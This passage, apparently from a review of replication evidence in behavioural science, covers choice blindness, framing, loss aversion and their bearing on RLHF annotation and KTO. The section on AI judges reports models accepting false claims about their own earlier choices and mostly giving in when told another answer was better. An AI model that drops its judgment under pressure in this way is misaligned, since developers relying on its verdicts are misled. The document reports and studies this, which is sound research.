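Other laboratories have reproduced the finding that people seldom object to a swap immediately. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who objected to 16.9% of swaps at the time. But by the end of the session, 75% of participants had reported a problem with the task. The swaps also made people like the rejected faces relatively more, but this shift was gone about two weeks later.

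In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues reported detection rates of about 20% and 14% in two laboratory experiments. In the first, a fake Windows error interrupted the task, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it. When the actor seemed incompetent, 44% of participants reported the next swap, compared with 11% when he seemed competent and 13% when there was no error. The three groups had performed similarly before the interruption, so the difference probably reflects how ready people were to suspect a mistake. The study was a registered report, which makes it the closest thing to a preregistered replication. There appears to be no multi-lab replication.

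Most of these rates count only people who speak up without prompting. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether the others had failed to notice. They ran one experiment with color photographs and another with faces, made eight swaps per person, and showed each swapped picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation. Afterwards they told participants about the swaps and asked them to identify the swapped pairs. The table compares immediate detection with total detection after later questioning, and includes an eyewitness experiment, *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*.

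| Study | Material | Swaps noticed at once | Swaps noticed at once or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | 26% at most |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness* | Eyewitness identification | 19% | 61% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Color photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces | 60% | 72% |

In the photograph experiment, ten people never objected during the task, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with the swap and made up reasons. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they did not report, as pupils do when people are surprised. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had silently noticed 65.5% of all unreported swaps.

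That estimate depends heavily on the type of picture. Participants later identified 83% of the unreported swaps of photographs but only 29% of the unreported swaps of faces. A person may also work out afterwards which picture was swapped without having noticed at the time. Failing to report a swap is therefore poor evidence of not noticing it, but some swaps, particularly of unfamiliar faces, probably do go unnoticed.

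### Annotators comparing AI answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preference judgments. After half of the comparisons, participants saw one answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected, with no label or second answer to compare it with.

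Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. Wu gives a margin of error of 86% to 94%, calculated as if the 200 swaps were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because each person contributed four swaps and people differed in how readily they objected.

The written justifications suggest that participants remembered more than the 91% figure implies. AI raters sorted the justifications by which answer they described, and Wu reports that every classification was then checked by hand.

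| What the justification contained | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit objection to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details of the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 justifications in the third row clearly show people defending an answer they had rejected. The 69 in the second row describe the answer the person had actually picked, which suggests they still remembered something about it. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original choice as detection. A similar rule here could raise the detection rate from 9% to as much as 43.5%. Nine participants who never objected during the task also described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

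The comparisons may also have been unusually easy to forget. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They may have had unusual tastes, or they may have rushed or seen little difference between the answers and so had little reason to remember their choices. Wu acknowledges that professional annotators may behave differently and that their software often keeps both answers on screen. The study had 50 participants and apparently has not been replicated, so the 91% can't be taken as a general rate for annotators.

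### AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges, so Wu tested fifteen of them on 200 pairs of answers each. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were smaller or older than today's best. Each model picked an answer and explained why. Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six did so 4.1% to 33% of the time.

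The models could detect the error by rereading the conversation, which still contained their choice and their reasons. In a second version, they gave their choice without reasons. Acceptance of the false claims rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, with the largest increase in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim. Wu's summary that blindness surges "from near-zero to over 50%" therefore describes an extreme case.

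Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received the correct version of this test, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This is a good reason to record an AI judge's verdict before anyone can argue with it. It is weaker evidence against ordinary AI judging, in which the model compares two answers once and nobody replies.

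### Deliberately corrupted labels

In a third experiment, Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu trained models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training labels, then tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. Wu measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher, and reward margin, the average amount by which it scored the preferred answer above the rejected one.

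The margin halved at an estimated 16.3% corruption in DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 32.6% in Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20%, and 4.5 at 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts much of this gap between the two measures. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, which gives a score difference of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If a developer reverses 20% of labels at random, A wins

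0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the recorded comparisons, and the difference falls to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The margin has more than halved, but A still scores higher, so accuracy is unchanged. With unlimited data, random reversals below 50% would never change which answer wins. In practice they make the ranking harder to learn, so some accuracy is lost.

Errors concentrated on particular pairs can do more harm than this. Wu nearly destroyed the signal in both models by reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. People are more likely to let a swap pass when they were unsure of their choice, so any resulting mistakes would probably fall on close comparisons.

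Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 AI answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on clean labels then graded the picks. As corruption increased, the picks beat a random answer by less and less, and at 50% corruption they were no better than random. But the corrupted models scored their own picks higher the more answers they had to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady progress. Because the grader was itself a reward model, the test did not show whether people would have liked the chosen answers less.

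### From a missed swap to a wrong label

Together, the three experiments do not show that choice blindness corrupts RLHF. Wu reversed the training labels at rates fixed in advance, and none of the reversals came from the 50 annotators. The 91% figure measures how often people said nothing after a swap. Ordinary annotation software does not swap people's choices, so 91% is not an error rate that can be compared with the 16% or 33% at which the margin halved.

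The order of events also matters, because an annotator's click produces the label, and the swap in Wu's experiment came after the click. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. When the page then displayed the other explanation, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant didn't object and praised it as accurate. The praise was misplaced, but the participant had originally clicked the better answer. Wu argues that it makes no difference whether silent participants noticed the swap, because a platform would receive the same corrupted label either way, but this holds only if something has already replaced their choice.

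A missed swap shows that a person remembered the choice poorly, cared little about it, or preferred not to object. In each case, the original judgment could still have been sound. To find out whether the label was unreliable, a developer would have to show the same pair again and ask for a new choice, as in the three-day retest described earlier.

Some developers also ask annotators to confirm earlier choices or to write reasons that later serve as training data. The swap experiments show that people can miss an error when they confirm a choice, and that a fluent reason may have little to do with the original choice. Annotators are also unlikely to catch every software fault that mixes up their answers. Developers can guard against this by keeping both answers visible and checking a sample of stored labels against the original clicks.

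Choice blindness has replicated in a narrower form. Independent laboratories have repeatedly found that many people do not object when their choice is swapped and will justify the one they were given, but the rate varies widely, and many of those who don't object have noticed the swap. The finding does not support the claim that RLHF labels are wrong, because no experiment has yet linked missing a swap to having made a bad judgment in the first place.

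## Framing effects

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts lead people to different choices. Researchers use the word "framing" for three separate things. In risky-choice framing, they describe a sure outcome and a gamble either as gains or as losses. In attribute framing, they describe a single quality in positive or negative terms, such as a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. In message framing, they stress either the benefits of following advice or the disadvantages of ignoring it. All three could matter to AI developers, who word annotation questions and train models whose answers are also framed. But replication results differ greatly among the three.

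### The disease problem

The best-known example of risky-choice framing comes from a 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and chose between two programs to fight it. Each participant read one of two versions of the problem.

| Version | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
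|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The two sure programs have the same result, since saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 dead. The two gambles are also identical, and each saves an average of 1/3 × 600 = 200 people. Either the sure program or the gamble is a reasonable choice, but a consistent person would choose the same one in both versions. The share choosing the sure program should therefore be about equal in two randomly assigned groups. Instead it differed by 50 percentage points, which implies that at least half of the participants would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

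The effect has replicated at about half its original size. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, the report of the first Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues gave the problem to 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people and found d = 0.60, compared with a little over 1.1 for the original percentages. The gap shrank from 50 percentage points to roughly 29. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* also estimates about 0.60 after correcting the published literature for publication bias. Such close agreement is unusual because meta-analyses often overstate the effects that multi-lab replications find.

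The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the problem on people who were living through an outbreak. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) analyzed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries, who imagined the disease striking their own country. The effect was d = 0.69 and slightly larger among people more worried about the virus. Im and Chen found a similar effect in 49 countries, but they used the same survey, so their analysis does not count as a second replication.

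*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) found almost no effect when it presented the problem to 1,000 Americans as a decision about lifting COVID-19 restrictions. Responses to the versions differed by about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Gaines compared this result with 11 other estimates from 2020. None was as large as the original effect, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate. The failure looks like an exception, though it suggests that the effect can depend on how researchers set up the choice.

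The effect also appears among online workers, who resemble many annotators. *Online panels in social science research* reports that 73.7% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the sure program when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 41.0% did when they were described as deaths. About a quarter of the workers had seen the problem before, but this did not measurably change the effect.

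Many Labs 2 replicated another problem from the 1981 paper, so it does not add to this evidence. According to FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, participants imagined buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and could save money on one of them by going to another branch of the store. Of 7,228 people, 49% would make the trip if the cheap item was on sale, compared with 32% if the expensive one was (d = 0.40). That effect is well above the median d of 0.15 that Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) report across the project's 28 findings in *Many Labs 2*.

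A registered report, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, failed to reproduce the 1981 finding that people are more willing to make a trip to save $5 on a $15 calculator than on a $125 one. But its effect sizes imply that only about 11% of participants would have made the trip for the cheap calculator and 7% for the expensive one, compared with 68% and 29% in 1981. Perhaps a $5 discount now tempts too few people for the framing to make much difference.

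### Whether "200 saved" means exactly 200

The claim that people are inconsistent assumes they read "200 people will be saved" as exactly 200. Some critics argue that many people read it as at least 200. The sure program would then save 200 or more, which is better than the gamble's average of 200. If people likewise read "400 people will die" as at least 400, the sure program is worse than the gamble. Someone who chose the sure program in one version and the gamble in the other would be responding sensibly to different information.

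Experiments conflict on whether ambiguous wording explains the framing effect. In 2014 David Mandel reported that the effect vanished when the problem specified that the numbers were exact and returned when "at least" was added. Most participants, when asked, had read the numbers in the standard wording as minimums. In 2016 Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin used instructions, examples and quizzes to make sure that participants understood the missing information. Those who read the numbers as exact still showed a robust framing effect. Ambiguous wording can therefore contribute to the effect but does not seem necessary for it.

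Related experiments changed how much of the gamble participants could see. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) repeated a study by Kühberger and Tanner with 1,119 people in China, using problems such as a fish disease in a lake. In the original study, 30% chose the gamble in the positive version and 61% in the negative version when the description was complete. When Kühberger and Tanner deleted the outcome in which nobody is saved (or, in the negative version, nobody dies), the figures were 52% and 48%. When they deleted the other outcome instead, the gap grew, to 23% and 78%. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a preregistered replication.

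This result is a problem for prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of the effect, because saving nobody adds nothing to a gamble's value, so deleting the mention of it should change nothing. Zhou and colleagues favor fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people reduce the options to their gist. In the complete positive version, the choice is between saving some people and possibly saving none, so the sure program looks better. Without the mention of saving none, both options amount to saving some people. But the result also fits the "at least" objection, because only the sure program's description is incomplete in the standard problem, and the deletion makes both incomplete.

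The effect of framing on choices is well established, but researchers disagree about whether it shows irrationality. This dispute matters less for annotation than for theories of choice, because the label changes either way. It still gives designers a reason for caution, since annotators may find different information in two questions that the designer considers equivalent.

### Qualities and persuasive messages

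Attribute framing involves no gamble, so evidence from the disease problem does not establish whether it works. *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* reports an experiment in which people chose between two drugs after reading a replication rate worded positively or negatively. At a rate of 92%, 93% of participants favored one of the drugs with the positive wording, but only 42% did with the negative wording. The effect was significant in five of six conditions, all but the one with a replication rate of 8%, where the figures were 62% and 54%. Each condition had only about 100 participants, and attribute framing appears to have no multi-lab replication like the disease problem's.

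This kind of framing could affect RLHF through the answers that annotators read. Suppose one answer about an operation gives its survival rate and another gives the equivalent death rate. If annotators prefer the first because it sounds better, the reward model would learn to favor positive wording. No experiment appears to have tested this, but one easily could by pairing answers that differ only in how they state a number.

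Message framing has a much weaker record. In an experiment that Charles Dorison and colleagues reported in 2022, 15,929 people in 84 countries read COVID-19 advice stressing either that following it would protect people or that ignoring it would endanger them. The second wording, a loss frame, made people more anxious but had little or no effect on their attitudes to policy, their intentions or their interest in further information. The result held across three variants of the wording and 560 ways of processing and analyzing the data.

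An earlier meta-analysis of 93 studies, published by Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen in 2007, had found a similar result. Gain-framed messages about preventing disease were only very slightly more persuasive than loss-framed ones (r = 0.03). Anyone testing an AI system for manipulation should therefore not assume that loss wording will change what people do. But a test that measures only beliefs and behavior would miss the added anxiety, which may be a harm in itself.

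### Wording and layout in annotation

The largest controlled experiment on annotation design varied the layout of the task. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts for judging whether tweets contained offensive language or hate speech. Everyone read the same definitions, and each layout covered the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Marked as offensive language | Marked as hate speech |
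|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Layout changed the shares of tweets that annotators flagged as offensive language and as hate speech by about seven percentage points each. Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small, older language model, on the labels from each layout and tested every version on labels from all five. Layout had a modest effect on how well the models learned the task. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the feature, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models did no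 better on labels from the layout they had trained on than on labels from the others.

This kind of shift matters more for yes-or-no labels than for comparisons. If a new layout makes every answer seem slightly more harmful, some borderline answers will cross the threshold and receive a different label. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so an equal increase in both has no effect. The wording or layout can change a comparison only when it affects one answer more than the other.

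What annotators do before they start can also change their ratings. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender for harm. Sixty of them first talked to a chatbot about their own experiences, and it wrote a short personal narrative they could consult while rating. These sixty gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5 and called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful. The rest gave an average of 2.78 and called 9.5% clearly harmful.

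The annotators also agreed with one another less. Munir and colleagues take this as evidence that the conversation brought out different perspectives and did not simply hint at a desired answer. But a hint that only some annotators picked up could also reduce agreement. The researchers chose posts that people with different backgrounds would probably read differently, so they regard the effect as an upper bound for ordinary data.

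Some researchers want to use this sensitivity to improve the data. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the formula that the reward model assumes. Participants compared short routes driven by a vehicle in a simple grid game, where each move subtracted a point, a coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. One such formula scores a route by the points it collects, and another by regret, the amount lost by not making the best available decisions. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal may do well on points but badly on regret.

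Training people to judge by either points or regret made their choices fit that rule significantly better, with ten people in each group. When participants learned the rule in one game and then judged routes in another, training still worked for points but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a new game were too tiring together.

Changing only the question had weaker effects. The neutral version asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". With nine people per group, the shift towards the intended rule was small and significant only for points. In another test with random outcomes and ten people per group, neither new question significantly shifted choices towards its intended rule, and one significantly shifted them towards the other rule.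 The statistical tests compared individual judgments, although each person supplied dozens, so even the significant results are less certain than they look.

These questions also differ in meaning, so a difference in answers is not strictly a framing effect. Someone can prefer one path and say, without contradiction, that another had better immediate outcomes. A closer test would use two wordings with the same meaning, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. They take different answers to the two wordings as evidence that the annotator may have had no settled preference, or that the task may have distorted it.

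The first Many Labs project replicated an old survey finding that people are more willing to say a government should not "allow" something than to say it should "forbid" it. Wording could plausibly affect answers in the same way when annotators are asked what an AI system should be allowed to say. Replacing people with AI annotators would not remove the problem, since *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) treats variation between task designs as a source of uncertainty in language models' labels too.

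### Weighting comparisons by likely bias

If some comparisons reflect a bias, a developer could give them less weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a rationality parameter, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB))).

When β is 1, this is the usual formula. When β is 0, the probability is 50% whatever the scores, so the comparison teaches the reward model nothing. Developers normally use one value of β for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to estimate D, the probability that a bias influenced the annotator's choice, and calculate a separate β for each comparison:

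β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. An estimate of D = 0.2 then gives β = 0.998, while D = 0.6 gives 0.002. With these settings, the method comes close to keeping the comparisons for which the judge estimates D below 0.4 and deleting the rest.

Horter and colleagues ran their test on questions designed to trigger known biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. A typical question is whether Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second answer appeals to many people but cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For each question, they created three training labels that favored the biased answer and one that favored the correct one.

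A model trained with β fixed at 1 answered about 1.7% of 2,900 test questions correctly, compared with 67.6% for the new method and 42.4% for the same model before this training. This failure is unsurprising because the biased answer is preferred in three out of four comparisons and so gets the higher score. The new method reverses that ranking by giving the three biased labels almost no weight. It also helped when biased and correct labels were equally common, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 82.7%.

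The judge has to assess the annotator's actual choice. In a smaller test, Horter and colleagues set β according to how likely each question was to provoke a bias, regardless of which answer the annotator chose. Accuracy was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. This makes sense because reducing the weight of all four labels equally leaves the biased answer with the same three-to-one majority.

The gains depend on how well the judge recognizes the biased answer. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four where the judge's accuracy was close to chance. The experiment compared the method only with fixed or random values of β, so it did not test whether deleting the suspect comparisons or training directly on the judge's preferences would work as well.

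The experiment also does not depend on whether the biases replicate in people, because the researchers generated the biased labels themselves, but the method's practical value does. Some of the eight biases in the smaller dataset have replicated well. The first Many Labs project reproduced versions of the gambler's fallacy, the sunk cost effect and anchoring in numerical estimates. This form of anchoring is better supported than the price anchoring discussed earlier. But evidence that people make these errors in puzzles does not show how often annotators make them when they compare AI answers. The researchers assumed the three-to-one ratio, and nobody has tested the method on biased judgments from real annotators.

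Framing is not among those eight biases, and this method would have difficulty detecting it. Someone who chooses the sure program in the lives-saved version may have responded to the wording or may simply dislike risk. A judge who sees only that choice cannot tell which, because identifying a framing effect requires comparing answers to both versions. On contested questions, the judge could also mistake a sincere majority view for a bias and remove it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this danger of paternalism. A safer approach to framing is to assign equivalent wordings at random and check whether the preferred answer changes.

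Risky-choice framing has survived in reduced form. Its effect is about half as strong as first reported, but still large enough to reverse the majority's choice in many samples. Attribute framing has provisionally survived in reduced form too. Its effects can be large, but the evidence for it here is much thinner. Message framing did not survive as a general way to change attitudes or intentions, although loss-framed messages make people more anxious. Developers can't reliably estimate from these findings how far a rewording will shift annotators' comparisons of AI answers, so they have to measure the effect for each task.

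## Loss aversion and prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky used to explain the disease problem, is a general account of how people choose between risky options. Its most famous component is loss aversion, the idea that losing a sum of money matters more to people than gaining the same sum. In 2024, researchers derived a method for training language models from the theory and named it after Kahneman and Tversky. Whether loss aversion is real is a separate question from whether the method draws on it.

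### The value function

Expected utility theory, the older account, assumes that people judge a bet by the total wealth it could leave them with. In prospect theory, people judge each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what they have now. If x is the change from that point, a common form of the value function is

v(x) = x^ρ for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ for losses (x < 0).

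The exponent ρ controls how quickly sensitivity fades as amounts grow. When it is below 1, the difference between $100 and $200 feels larger than the difference between $1,100 and $1,200. This makes people cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a sure loss. The coefficient λ multiplies every loss, so a person is loss averse if λ is above 1 and loss tolerant if it is below 1.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman reported median values of 0.88 for ρ and 2.25 for λ. With these values, gaining $100 is worth 57.5 and losing $100 is worth −129.5. Someone who gives heads and tails equal weight would refuse a coin toss to win or lose $100, and would need a prize of about $251 to risk losing $100.

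The theory also holds that people do not weight outcomes by their actual probabilities. To value a bet, the theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its weight and adds the results. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that people on average overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Using their average estimates in a standard weighting formula, a 5% chance counts as about 12% and a 95% chance as about 88%.

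### The 1979 choices in 19 countries

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper relied on hypothetical choices, with 64 to 141 people answering each problem. In one problem, 80% preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. In another, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second problem is the first with both chances divided by four, so expected utility theory predicts the same preference in each. Prospect theory attributes the switch to the extra weight people give to certainty.

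Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 20 original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with amounts converted to current local money. The original argument depended on 13 contrasts between pairs of problems like the two above. Twelve of these replicated in the pooled data, as did 89% of the tests of these contrasts within individual countries. For single problems, 77% of the country-level effects were smaller than in 1979.

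All the inconsistent results concerned the reflection effect, in which people who avoid risk over gains seek it over losses. Three contrasts that tested this effect replicated in 84%, 63% and 16% of countries, while the other ten contrasts replicated in every country. In the weakest case, the pooled sample split almost evenly between the two options for both gains and losses, so there was no preference to reverse. Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could account for 91% of choices, but this overstates the evidence for the theory because it includes the 44% of choices that expected utility theory also allows.

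This replication doesn't test loss aversion, because none of the 1979 problems combined a possible gain with a possible loss. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options and cancels out, so the choice would be the same whether λ was 0.5 or 5. The press release *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, defined loss aversion as a preference for small guaranteed outcomes over larger risky ones, but that is risk aversion, which people can show when there is nothing to lose. Ruggeri and colleagues wrote that their study leaves criticisms of loss aversion open.

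It is also unclear whether the replicated patterns reveal stable attitudes to risk. Imai and colleagues found that the method of questioning was the best predictor of the estimates. For example, the value function looks straighter when participants work through a list of choices than when they face one choice at a time. This resembles the preference reversals between choosing and pricing. They also cite an experiment in which Ryan Oprea removed the risk from such problems but kept their complexity, and people still distorted the probabilities in much the same way. Some of what looks like an attitude to risk may therefore come from the difficulty of the calculation.

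### How large λ is

For decades, researchers used Tversky and Kahneman's figure of 2.25 as the typical strength of loss aversion, though it came from 25 graduate students who answered hypothetical questions. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient (λ) from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

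Earlier meta-analyses gave lower figures for loss aversion. In 2014 Nico Neumann and Ulf Böckenholt examined 109 estimates from studies of how consumers choose brands and found an average of 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, reanalyzed the raw data from 17 articles on bets with both gains and losses. They fitted the same model to each dataset and found an average of 1.31. Using one model avoids mixing results from incompatible formulas, but their analysis covers far fewer studies.

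The average λ can be near 2 even when many people are not loss averse. In a 2021 working paper version of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, about 94% of the estimates were above 1, but each estimate summarized a whole sample of people. If 60 people in a sample of 100 have a λ of 3 and the other 40 have a λ of 0.5, the mean is 2.0, even though 40% of the sample is loss tolerant.

*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) measured each participant's λ in three surveys representative of the US population, with 3,000 participants in all. The researchers paid participants according to their choices and selected each new question based on earlier answers. About half of the participants were loss tolerant (57% in a 20-question version and 47% to 55% in a 10-question version). Among students at the University of Pittsburgh, the share was between 16% and 32%.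 Colin Camerer co-wrote both this study and the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, so the conflict is not simply between rival research groups.

A single question shows the difference without any elaborate modeling. Participants could take nothing, or accept a bet with a 50% chance of winning $10 and a 50% chance of losing $12. If ρ is 1 and people weight both chances equally, the value of the bet is

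0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × λ × 12 = 5 − 6λ.

The bet has positive value only if λ is below 5/6, or about 0.83. At the meta-analytic mean of 1.955, its value is −6.7, and even someone with a λ of 1 should refuse it. Lowering ρ to 0.88 raises the threshold only to 0.85, so the curvature of the value function makes little difference here. Yet 60% of a representative sample of 1,000 people accepted the bet, compared with 28% of 437 students. Economists who forecast the results expected about 30% acceptance in both groups.

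### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of participants probably explains part of the gap. Most earlier studies used students, and in the representative surveys people with more education or higher scores on reasoning tests were more loss averse. Among participants under 35 with a college education, only 31% were loss tolerant, close to the share among students, but that subgroup contained just 138 people. Student samples can't be the whole explanation, though, because an earlier survey of the general population reported a median λ of 2.38.

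That survey illustrates a problem of question design. None of its 56 bets would lose money on average, so participants could not reveal strong loss tolerance. Chapman and colleagues also cite experiments in which λ was higher when the possible gains and losses covered different ranges. Their own procedure started by assuming that people are loss averse, with an average λ of 2.3, but they still found widespread loss tolerance. A more traditional method, in which participants completed lists of choices, classed 54% or 42% of the general sample as loss tolerant, depending on the type of list.

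Publication bias may have raised the averages too. Researchers came to expect a λ of about 2, and Chapman and colleagues found that some papers reported high rates of loss tolerance only in footnotes or without comment. Both the 2018 and 2024 meta-analyses show signs of publication bias. Its size is uncertain, but the gap between meta-analyses and replications on other topics is a reason to treat the average with caution.

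In the representative surveys, Chapman and colleagues gave participants money at the start and deducted any losses from it, so nobody could finish poorer than they began. People may gamble more freely with money they have just received, which may have raised acceptance somewhat, but this is unlikely to explain the difference between the general sample and the students. The students also received starting money, and they accepted the bet less than half as often. The general sample was not reckless in other choices, since only 39% preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. A model in which people counted every outcome as a gain, because of the starting money, predicted 59% of choices in the longer version, compared with 74% for the usual model. Loss-tolerant people also reported more gambling in daily life.

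### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Standard RLHF trains a reward model before it trains the language model. A popular alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which does not need pairs. It learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, such as answers users rate with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

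Training begins with two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference model, stays fixed while the other changes. For each answer, KTO calculates

r = ln(probability under the changing model / probability under the reference model).

A positive r means that training has made the answer more likely. KTO compares r with a reference point, z0, which represents the average r across answers from the model being trained. Generating new answers to measure this average would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. They replace any negative estimate with zero.

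The value of an answer is then

v = λD × σ(β(r − z0)) if the answer is desirable

v = λU × σ(β(z0 − r)) if it is undesirable.

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The parameter β controls how quickly the curve levels off, and λD and λU are weights for desirable and undesirable answers. Training reduces the loss, which is λD − v for a desirable answer and λU − v for an undesirable one, averaged over all examples. Suppose both weights are 1 and β(r − z0) is 1. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the loss is 0.27 if the answer is desirable and 0.73 if it is undesirable. Training therefore raises the probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones.

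KTO keeps the idea of a reference point but changes most of the original function.

| Part of the theory | Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Money gained or lost | Change in the log probability of an answer |
| Shape | Power function, which keeps growing | S-shaped curve, which levels off |
| Loss aversion | λ multiplies every loss | Separate weights for good and bad answers, both 1 by default |
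| Probability weighting | Included | Left out |

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function because it made training numerically unstable. They left out probability weighting because people do not see the full range of answers a model could give. They acknowledge that people almost certainly do not judge text by the value function that describes how they judge monetary bets.

### Whether the default contains any loss aversion

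With both weights set to 1, KTO's value function has no loss aversion. Its logistic curve satisfies σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), so equal moves above and below the reference point change the value by equal amounts. For a desirable answer, moving from 0 to 1 on the scale β(r − z0) adds 0.23, and moving from 0 to −1 subtracts 0.23. In prospect theory, with λ at 2.25, the loss would be 2.25 times as large as the gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe equal weights as "loss-neutral".

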